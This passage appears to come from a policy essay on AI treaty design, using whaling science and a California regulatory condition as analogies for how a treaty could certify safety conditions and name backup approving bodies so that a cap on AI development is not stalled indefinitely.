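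The whaling scientists also answered the question they had been given, but governments then set new political tests. An AI treaty can't stop governments from raising new concerns, but it can separate those concerns from the question of safety. One body could certify that a safety condition is met and publish that finding, even if governments then refuse to raise the cap for another reason. Developers would know that more safety tests wouldn't help, and voters would know their government's real objection.

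California's condition depends on a federal government that has no duty to meet it. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a rule that the cap can rise only after an American agency has approved an alignment technique. The agency might lack money or staff, or a president might order it to stop work. Negotiators could name a second body whose approval would also count, and pay both from the members' common fund. For each condition, they should also ask who would have to do the work and what that person or agency would lose by never finishing it.
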